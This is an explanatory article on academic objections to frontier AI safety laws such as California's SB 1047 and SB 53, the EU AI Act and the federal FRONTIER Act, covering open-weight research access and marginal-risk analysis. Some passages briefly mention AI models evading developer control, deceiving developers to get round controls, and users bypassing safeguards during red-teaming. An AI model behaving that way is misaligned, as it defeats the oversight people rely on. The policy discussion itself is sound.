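# Academic objections to frontier AI safety regulation

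## What frontier AI safety rules require and which researchers object

Frontier AI safety regulation places legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models in order to prevent catastrophic harm. It became a political issue in 2024, when the California legislature passed SB 1047 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all adopted rules of this kind, and several federal proposals were pending in the US Congress. Researchers disagree sharply about these rules. Critics argue that they would damage open research, rest on harms nobody can forecast, use a poor measure to decide which models to cover, favour large companies, or draw attention from the harms AI systems already cause, though few critics hold all of these views.

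A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually identify these models by cost or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP).

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can later change the model or switch it off. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can never change or switch off other people's copies, which is why open-weight models come up in nearly every argument about these laws.

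Catastrophic risk, in this debate, means the chance of mass casualties, very large economic loss or loss of human control over AI. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines it more exactly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must provide help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

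The distinction between transparency rules and substantive rules also matters for judging the objections. A transparency rule requires a developer to publish, report or document something, without specifying how safe the model must be. A substantive rule requires the developer to meet a safety standard, obtain permission or bear liability for harm. In practice, some laws have features of both. A law that requires a company to follow its own published safety plan can penalize the company for breaking that plan, but the company can comply by promising little and keeping to it.

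### The case for regulating frontier models

The standard academic statement of the case for regulation is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues at universities, think tanks and AI companies. It covers models that could pose dangers such as helping a novice design a biological weapon or escaping human control, and gives three reasons why ordinary after-the-fact law would handle them poorly.

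Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model's average error on its training data will fall, but much less well which skills it will gain. Some skills appear only after release, when users find better prompts, attach tools such as a web browser, or train the model further. Tests before release therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do.

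Deployed models are also hard to make safe. Developers do not know how to specify the behaviour they want so that it holds for every input, and users keep finding ways round the safeguards. Capabilities also spread, because running a copy of a frontier model costs much less than training one. Others can get a copy if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it, and rivals can build something similar.

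If all this is right, a model may be in wide use before an incident reveals what it can do, and if its weights are public, it may be impossible to recall. Prosecuting people only after they misuse a model would then come too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed duties for developers that begin before release. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed about what is being developed, and enforcement, which might include requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model. Their minimum standards were risk assessment before deployment, external scrutiny, deployment decisions based on the results, and monitoring afterwards. They acknowledged that such rules could slow innovation and that large companies might capture the regulator.

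The argument gives reasons why after-the-fact law would fail if models had such capabilities, but the claim that they have them, or soon will, needs separate evidence. Many academic critics dispute that claim. Others accept it, at least for the sake of argument, but say that duties on developers are the wrong remedy.

### SB 1047 and its veto

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a bill based on much of this case. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, described the bill in the weeks between its passage and the governor's decision. Other state AI laws dealt mostly with what systems produced, such as discriminatory decisions or undisclosed synthetic content, while SB 1047 regulated how they were developed.

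It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, and expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, guard the model against theft and misuse, and build in the ability to shut it down. Before using or releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm" and put safeguards in place. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol in redacted form, send it to the state attorney general and report safety incidents. Employees who raised concerns would have had legal protection.

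The heart of the bill was a duty to take "reasonable care" against critical harm. Academics who supported the bill set out its liability in four conditions, all of which had to hold, in an *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*:

- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a crime the model carried out autonomously, or something equally grave.
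- The model exceeded both the cost and the compute threshold. According to the letter, no model then in existence did.
- A search engine, a weak model or public information could not have served the same purpose.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care.

On this reading, a developer who had taken reasonable care would have owed nothing under the bill, even after a catastrophe. The attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court for an order, but could have sought civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to a person or property. Earlier drafts had included a new state agency, criminal penalties for perjury, and a stricter standard of "reasonable assurance". Kohler noted that some advocates considered the amended bill a watered-down compromise. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it. Anthropic, which the bill would also have covered, gave it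 measured support after the changes.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill selected its targets. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is a law that covers more developers, but most of the bill's critics wanted it to cover fewer.

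### The rules that followed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier models. Li, a computer scientist, had campaigned against the bill. The group's June 2025 report leaned towards disclosure and outside verification. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took the same approach, and Newsom signed it that September.

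SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. SB 53 leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory audit and the shutdown requirement that were in its predecessor, SB 1047.

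New York similarly softened its RAISE Act in a single year. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53, and those amendments removed the prohibition. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

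The European Union went further with its AI Act. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, with lighter requirements for open models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and mitigate the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate makes this a substantive rule. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a provider or order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

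The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released shortly after the Illinois bill passed (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

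The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a transparency report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and pay for a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

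To be good enough, precautions must ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. This standard is demanding because an assessor would have to make some estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which several academic critics say nobody can estimate.

The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension would last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government has to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. In exchange for all this, the bill would stop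 states from imposing new duties on developers over frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the target is the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

None of it is law, and accounts of the bill's progress differ. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, wrote in late November that the frontier bills had all stalled in committee. Faisal added that the chair of the House Energy Committee had declared in September that the FRONTIER Act would not advance, and that Obernolte and Trahan had since released a revised outline. The claim about the chair comes from a small outlet and deserves some caution, but the lack of a floor vote seems undisputed.

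The Senate has made no more progress. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two weeks later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the negotiations had stalled. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced a rival House outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors will have to start again in January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and the new Congress convenes with Democrats in control of both chambers. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that the subject of SB 1047 should be left to the federal government. Anthropic doubted that Congress would deal with it adequately, and so far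 Congress has not.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Main duties | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Reasonable care, safeguards, shutdown ability, audits, liability | Substantive |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | Transparency |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Transparency |
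| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Same family as the California and New York laws | Mainly transparency |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation for all; testing and risk mitigation for the largest | Both |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill; no floor vote | Reports and audits; verification and emergency orders at the top | Both |

Most of the academic objections date from 2023 and 2024, when the proposals under discussion were licences and SB 1047's liability provisions. The fear that regulation would harm open research applies less to SB 53 than it did to SB 1047, because a duty to publish a safety plan does not stop anyone from releasing model weights. Objections to compute thresholds still apply in full, because California, New York, the EU and the federal bill all use such thresholds.

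### Two letters to the governor

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. In September 2024 Hinton and Bengio asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, and LeCun asked him to veto it.

The supporters' letter has 81 signatories: 37 doctoral students, 7 postdoctoral researchers, and 37 professors, senior researchers and heads of research centres. The opposing letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, lists 228 signatories, though at least four people appear twice. Only about twenty give a university affiliation, and around half of those hold faculty posts. Most of the others are founders, executives, investors and engineers, and some work at free-market think tanks.

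The veto letter's larger number of signatures doesn't show that academics opposed the bill, and the 81 names on the supporting letter don't show that they favoured it. Signatories to both letters were volunteers, and the organisers of the supporting letter recruited academics, while the organisers of the veto letter recruited anyone. Academics disagreed even within the same institution. About 28 of the 81 supporters gave UC Berkeley as an affiliation, and the first three signatories of the veto letter, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, are Berkeley professors.

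The veto letter's signatories say they want regulation "grounded in evidence and concretely making AI safer" and argue that SB 1047 would instead stifle open-source development and discourage investment. The letter is short, and most of the reasoning is in the individual messages below it. Gonzalez predicted that the bill would kill open-source models, which researchers need for work on AI safety, among other things. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, wanted the law to regulate use cases and leave developers free to release open models without fear. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara worried that the University of California would have to divert resources from teaching and research.

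The supporters disagreed that law should look only at uses. They asked what "application" a regulator should have controlled if someone with no regard for the law uses a model to do massive damage. The criminal is responsible, but the developer was better placed than the victims to prevent the harm. Travis Porco, who signed the veto letter, compared developers to car makers, whom nobody expects to answer for criminals who misuse cars. That is true, but car makers must meet safety standards before they sell a car, and the supporters cited similar precedents in food, medicines and buildings. Neither side gains much from the analogy until someone settles whether a developer can foresee and prevent misuse of a general-purpose model as well as a car maker can foresee a brake failure.

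The supporters also argued that if the prospect of liability changes a company's mind about a release, the company itself must think the risk of catastrophe is too high. But a company may also fear a mistaken verdict, the cost of defending itself, or a standard of care that no court has yet interpreted. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in the veto letter that companies unsure what courts will count as reasonable will copy what everyone else does, and safety practices will stop improving. The supporters saw the same vagueness as an advantage, because a standard of reasonable care can rise as methods improve. Both effects are plausible, but the bill never became law, so there is no record to show which would have occurred.

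Supporters and opponents of the bill also disagreed about whether the science was ready. Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the bill's requirements premature because the science of AI safety was underdeveloped. Supporters replied that leading developers had already promised, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to test their models for severe risks and to hold back any whose risks they could not contain. They argued that a law would make this promise a duty and protect careful companies from being undercut. Their reply establishes that companies can carry out such tests, but it doesn't settle the harder question Lofgren was raising, which is whether the tests measure the right thing.

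The objections of the researchers below recur most often. These researchers do not share a single position. Several favour some regulation of AI, and Sara Hooker co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

- Fei-Fei Li (Stanford): duties such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models and hurt academic research most.
- Yann LeCun (New York University, and in 2024 also Meta): the law should govern applications of AI and leave research and development alone.
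- Rishi Bommasani (Stanford): restrictions on open models need evidence of the danger those models add to what people can already do with existing tools.
- Sara Hooker (in 2024 head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere): training compute is a poor and unstable guide to how risky a model is.
- Jeremy Howard (University of Queensland and the research group fast.ai): licensing and similar controls would concentrate power in a few large companies and governments.
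- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Princeton): nobody can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, and society should build up its defences instead of restricting models.
- Timnit Gebru (Distributed AI Research Institute) and Emily Bender (University of Washington): talk of hypothetical catastrophe distracts from the people AI systems harm now.

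## Whether the rules would damage open research

Many academic critics of SB 1047 worried more about the people who use the covered companies' models than about the companies themselves. They predicted that a company facing liability for what other people do with its model would stop publishing the weights. University researchers cannot afford to train frontier models, so they would lose the ones they study. Some of those researchers work on AI safety, so the critics expected the bill to set back that work too.

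Each step of this argument needs its own evidence. A company might keep publishing despite the liability, or stop for commercial reasons unrelated to the law. Researchers might also do most of their work on models too small for the law to cover.

The best-known version comes from Fei-Fei Li's 2024 essay in *Fortune*, published about three weeks before the legislature passed the bill. Li objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable, along with the culprit, for misuse of a model, although no developer can predict every use. She called the shutdown duty a "kill switch" and argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete. She argued that universities would suffer most, because they have much less data and computing power than large companies and rely on open models for teaching and research.

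Andrew Ng, an adjunct professor at Stanford and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) that even a careful developer might be afraid. He imagined a team that releases a model with safeguards it sincerely believes are reasonable. A few years later, after opinion has shifted, a prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were unreasonable. Leading researchers disagree about which harms models could cause, so the team cannot be sure what to guard against. Ng predicted that some teams would hire lawyers and others would not release their models.

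In a later essay for *Time*, after the legislature had softened the bill, Ng argued that discouraging the release of open models would make AI less safe, because academics use them to study cutting-edge systems, find problems and propose solutions. Joseph Gonzalez and Surya Ganguli made similar points in the veto letter, where Ganguli also credited open source with much of the innovation in the internet, operating systems and computer security. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia, added that people who build on open models depend on a few large organisations to train them, and that nobody else could take over if those organisations were deterred.

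### Liability for what other people do

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who supported the bill, answered Li in an open letter. On liability, he replied that developers would only need reasonable safeguards against a few kinds of disaster, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks, and would not have to predict every use of a model. Like the bill's other academic supporters, he noted that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily.

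Marcus was right about which harms counted, but Li was right that a developer could be liable for those harms when someone else caused them. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent its model and any "covered model derivatives" from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies that other people had combined with their own software. The developer had to account in its tests for how people might alter the model after training, and could not release the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

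An open developer would find that standard harder to meet, because after release it cannot block a user or add a safeguard, and users can train away the existing safeguards. It therefore has to make the right decision at release.

Open-source licences normally disclaim the author's liability, but this would not have protected the developer, because the bill voided any contract term that waived liability under it or shifted that liability to users. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. Damages after a catastrophe could have been far larger.

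Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that a company which negligently contributes to a catastrophe can already expect to lose in court. The bill would have added fines, a clear right for the attorney general to sue, and published safety plans that a court could hold against the developer. Its deterrent effect is only the effect of these additions, which is smaller than the effect of liability as a whole, though nobody has measured either.

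Some critics also thought the bill required more than it did. Ng quoted a duty to prevent unsafe modifications of "all covered model derivatives" and put an ellipsis where the final bill has "controlled by the developer". Context Fund, which opposed the bill, likewise complained in its *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* of a requirement to prevent downstream modifications. But the limit to derivatives the developer controls already appears in the June summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024). An open developer had to consider what strangers' modifications might lead to before releasing its model, but did not have to prevent those modifications, which would be impossible.

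The August amendments dealt with several of Ng's complaints by removing the perjury penalties and the new state agency, which Ng had expected lobbyists to capture. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained how the words "materially enabled" would limit liability. The original developer would not be responsible if a criminal turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch.

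The amendments did not remove the reason for Ng's fear of juries. The bill listed factors a court should consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it and how the plan compared with those of similar developers, but none was conclusive. A company considering an open release would still have had to guess how a court would judge it years later.

### The shutdown duty

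Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version, the kill switch requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control. The text supports him. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping the models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the requirement did not cover a copy once a student had downloaded it to their own computer.

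The June committee analysis had made the same point seven weeks before Li's essay, assuring the open-source community that "the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch". Li's description was therefore wrong when she published it, though the June version of the bill gave some grounds for confusion. Its definition listed "a covered model" without adding that the developer must control it. It also allowed the attorney general, after harm or an imminent threat, to ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights. According to Calvin, the August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies. Even before then, an order against the developer could not have erased copies on other people's machines.

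Mowshowitz argues that the shutdown clause favours open models. The ability to switch off a dangerous system is an important safeguard, and the bill excused open developers from providing it for any copy they had given away. That exemption should trouble people who think open models pose a serious danger, but it is hard to see how it could have devastated the open-source community.

### What academics would have had to do

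Marcus's third reply was that the bill's requirements were largely limited to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that companies able to spend that much are hardly "little tech". The cost threshold was also more stable than critics feared. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million figure, which would have risen with inflation. As computing became cheaper, the bill would have stopped covering models of a given size, and would not have begun to cover university models.

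A separate line applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The duties fell as follows:

| What someone does | Duties under SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| Downloads an open model, runs it or builds software on it | No developer duties |
| Fine-tunes it for less than $10 million | No developer duties |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Full developer duties for the new model |
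| Trains a covered model and publishes the weights | Full developer duties, including reasonable care about derivatives |
| Rents out a computing cluster large enough to train a covered model | Identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut down the machines they use |

Calvin adds that only the fine-tuner's own spending counted toward the $10 million. A laboratory that downloaded an already fine-tuned model would not have had to count what the developer had spent fine-tuning it. Almost no academic project would have spent close to $10 million.

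Li anticipated part of this reply by acknowledging that academic models fell below the threshold. She argued that they would cross it if governments invested in public AI research as she hoped. This remained true after the amendments, since a public laboratory that spent over $100 million on computing would have had the same duties as Google. But its model could also have been as dangerous as Google's, and a government able to pay for the training could pay for the safety plan too.

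The $10 million line did more for academics than any other clause, but it had a drawback that Marcus did not discuss. As Mowshowitz read it, the line protected fine-tuners by leaving the original developer responsible for what they made, which gave companies another reason to withhold the models academics use. If a small team spent $50,000 adapting an open model and somebody used the result in a catastrophic attack, the team would owe nothing as a developer, while the company that published the weights might have to show that it had taken reasonable care.

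The final bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Taken literally, this meant that a fine-tune costing less was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The June version had no dollar figure in this clause, so the gap was probably a drafting mistake made when the sponsors added the $10 million threshold. The gap might not have helped the original developer, because critical harm also included harm that the original model had materially enabled.

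Marcus finally complained that Li offered no alternative for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks. She called for public investment and "uniform and well-reasoned rules", and criticized the bill for ignoring bias and deepfakes, but she proposed nothing specific for the dangers Marcus named. The lack of an alternative matters to whether the bill was worth its costs, but it doesn't show that Li was wrong about what those costs would be.

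Li's claim that the law would directly burden students and academics holds only for a future public laboratory with a frontier-sized budget. Her claim that they would lose access to models if companies stopped publishing them is sound. Even Mowshowitz, who calls the general claim of harm to academia false, concedes that academics could lose out indirectly in this way.

### How much research depends on open weights

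Two studies have measured which models scientists use. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) listed 1,629 foundation models (large pretrained models that others can adapt to many tasks) and collected 522,248 papers that cite them. Because a paper can cite a model without using it, they classified the text around each citation to separate papers that mentioned a model as background from papers that used it or customised it with further training.

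They found that 78 percent of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. Scientists also customised open models more often, in 40 percent of adoptions compared with 18 percent for closed models. This supports Li's point that academics need to inspect and change a model's internals, which a company selling access may not allow.

But most of the models that scientists adopted were small. In 2024 nearly three-quarters had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and around two-fifths had fewer than 100 million. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the SB 1047 threshold. Over the whole period, 62 percent of use was of vision models, which do things like classify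 images, rather than language models. The typical model was at least three years old when the paper using it appeared.

The 78 percent figure is poor evidence that a frontier law would hurt science, because it mainly reflects research on models that no such law would cover. Trišović and colleagues estimate that by 2024 scientists across all fields had adopted models with over 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times in total. They suggest that the cost and technical difficulty of running large models may explain this. If so, many academics lack access to frontier models whether or not the weights are public.

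A critic of regulation could answer that the small numbers are the problem, and that science would benefit if researchers used larger models. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using larger models appeared in higher-impact journals and received more citations, even after they adjusted for field and year. But a well-funded laboratory is more likely both to run large models and to publish in leading journals, so the correlation doesn't show how much a poorer laboratory would gain from access to a larger model.

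The second study is more recent and covers only language models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million articles for model names. Dunivin then trained classifiers to remove false matches (such as "solar" energy for the SOLAR model), passing mentions, and statements that an author had used ChatGPT to help write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one.

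Dunivin then divided the papers into those that used one family of models, such as GPT or Llama, and those that used several. Single-family papers usually apply AI to some other question, while multi-family papers usually compare models and are closer to AI research proper. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 87.2 percent of multi-family papers included at least one.

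The second figure is probably more relevant to Ng's and Gonzalez's argument, since much research on AI safety compares models. It also slightly overstates how much research needs open models, because a researcher comparing ten systems may include one open model for completeness and could do without it.

The growth in open-weight use has come largely from Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers in 2026, and Chinese families together for about 60 percent. Dunivin compared papers whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution with papers that had no apparent link to China, adjusting for date and field:

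| Share of single-family papers in 2026 using | Chinese institution | No link to China |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese open-weight family | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Another open-weight family | 15.0% | 18.5% |

If a commitment to open science explained the difference, researchers at Chinese institutions should also have preferred open models from elsewhere, but they did not. Dunivin concludes that scientists choose models for a combination of performance, price, language and convenience, and that openness itself may matter little to them. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about two-fifths of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

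The results partly weaken the case against SB 1047, because California would have had little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou, and most of the open models researchers now choose might still have been released. But they also strengthen it, because researchers would have depended even more on Chinese developers if American companies had stopped publishing their best weights.

Neither study can show what a law would do. High usage shows how many researchers would be affected if open releases stopped, but the loss also depends on how many releases the law would prevent and how good the substitutes are. Weights that are already public would remain available, so research would continue but gradually fall behind as the newest open models aged.

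Falling behind could matter a great deal for safety research. With public weights, a researcher can keep a copy of the exact version tested, examine its internal workings, and try to remove its safeguards. Researchers can do much of this on small models, but some dangerous abilities may appear only in the most capable ones. Mowshowitz replies that few academics work on frontier models anyway and that Anthropic and other companies have been willing to help those who do. However, the companies can withdraw that access whenever they want.

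### Whether companies would have published anyway

The prediction also assumes that, without the law, companies would have kept publishing their best models. There are commercial reasons to doubt it. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, treat the decision as a game between a company with a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. The company picks a level of openness ω between 0 and 1, where values near 0 mean almost closed and 1 means fully open. The specialist then improves the model's performance from α₀ to α₁, which also stands for the revenue it earns. With no regulation, the company's payoff is

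[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω)

Here δ is the company's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the benefit to its reputation from an open one, and c is the cost of running the model for customers. The term α₀ω is the cost of preparing a model for open release.

Openness makes the specialist's work cheaper, so an open model improves more. If the specialist maximizes its profit, the company earns about (δ − c)α₀ from an almost closed model and ε(1 − c)/2 − (1 − ε)α₀ from a fully open one, where α₀ is the model's initial performance. As long as the company's share exceeds its running costs, the closed payoff rises with initial performance and the open payoff falls. Companies should therefore open their weaker models and keep their stronger ones closed, which matches what Qiu and colleagues observe in actual releases.

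The falling payoff depends partly on their assumption that a better model costs more to release. Their analysis of regulation also concerns rules like the EU AI Act, which exempt open models from some duties, so it can't predict the effect of SB 1047. Still, the falling payoff is a simple reason why frontier weights might stay private even without a safety law. Added liability would then matter most to companies that were close to undecided about releasing their weights.

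Scientists' use of closed models was growing faster than their use of open ones before any of these laws applied. Trišović and colleagues found that use of closed models grew by 423 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24 percent for open ones, though the closed models started from a much smaller base.

### Open models since the laws took effect

A direct test would count open releases by the developers each law covers, before and after the law took effect. Neither adoption study does this. Trišović and colleagues' data end in 2024, and Dunivin counts models in published papers, which appear months after the researchers chose their tools.

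In Dunivin's data, scientific use of open models kept rising in the first half of 2026, just after SB 53 came into force. Meta's Llama fell from 58.7 percent of multi-family papers in 2024 to 41.3 percent in 2026. But its share peaked in 2024, so the decline began before SB 53 applied, and Dunivin attributes it to competition from better or cheaper models.

SB 53 lacks the liability that critics of SB 1047 feared, so even clear evidence that releases had continued under it would not prove those critics wrong. The EU's duty to mitigate risk is a better test, but it has been enforceable for only a few months.

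A restriction on Chinese models would threaten researchers' access more directly than a frontier safety rule would. A safety rule affects researchers only if it changes what developers choose to publish, whereas an effective ban on Chinese models would stop researchers from using them even if their developers kept releasing them. On Dunivin's adjusted figures, Chinese families make up about a third of open-weight use in papers that use a single model family and have no link to China.

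### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers who cannot get a model's weights can still test it from outside, but only at the company's discretion. Many safety tests involve trying to bypass a model's safeguards, which terms of service commonly forbid. A researcher who finds a serious flaw may lose an account or face a legal threat.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against people who do good-faith safety research and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for that research. Its co-authors included Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who all criticise restrictions on open models. The California working group that Li co-led also backed safe harbours in its 2025 report. Supporters of regulation have good reason to agree,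 since Anderljung and colleagues made external scrutiny one of their minimum standards, and outsiders cannot scrutinise a model if testing it puts them at legal risk.

SB 1047's whistleblower protections covered employees, contractors and even unpaid advisers who assessed a model's risk of critical harm, but not academics with no connection to the company developing the model. Legislators could protect such researchers without deciding whether anyone should publish frontier weights.

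A safe harbour would let researchers report how a closed model responds to dangerous requests, but without the weights they still could not examine how the model produces its answers or rerun the tests after the company withdraws that version. To make both possible, companies would have to give outside researchers deeper access, for example by letting them work with the weights on company servers and by preserving old versions.

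## How much extra danger openly released models add

Open weights help scientists, but they also help anyone who wants to misuse a model. Researchers disagree about how much they help with misuse, partly because they use different baselines for comparison. For example, a language model can describe a dangerous virus accurately, but Wikipedia has much of the same information.

Critics of restrictions on open models ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it for open models as the extra risk to society from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act both include versions of this idea, with some exception for help that people could get from public sources.

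### Six steps, with phishing as the example

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their six-step method from computer security, where analysts set out who might attack a system, how, and what defenses already exist. One of the papers they examined was Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient). Hazell argued that criminals with little skill could run such scams on a large scale by having a language model write the emails.

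1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources. Hazell did this clearly.
2. Establish the existing risk. This is the harm the misuse already does without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no estimate of the damage spear phishing does overall.
3. Describe the existing defences. Hazell mentioned some, but hardly assessed how well the protections built into email services and operating systems work.
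4. Show that open models add risk. Hazell had no evidence that an open model would get a scam past those protections. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Hazell discussed detection tools that use AI, but not whether anyone needed more than the existing defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The argument depends on whether filters will fail, and on whether scam emails were already cheap to write without AI. Hazell did not examine either.

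Hazell may still be right. If filters let through a constant share of tailored messages, a criminal who sends a hundred times as many will reach a hundred times as many people. But establishing this would require data on filters and victims, which a demonstration that a model can write the emails doesn't provide.

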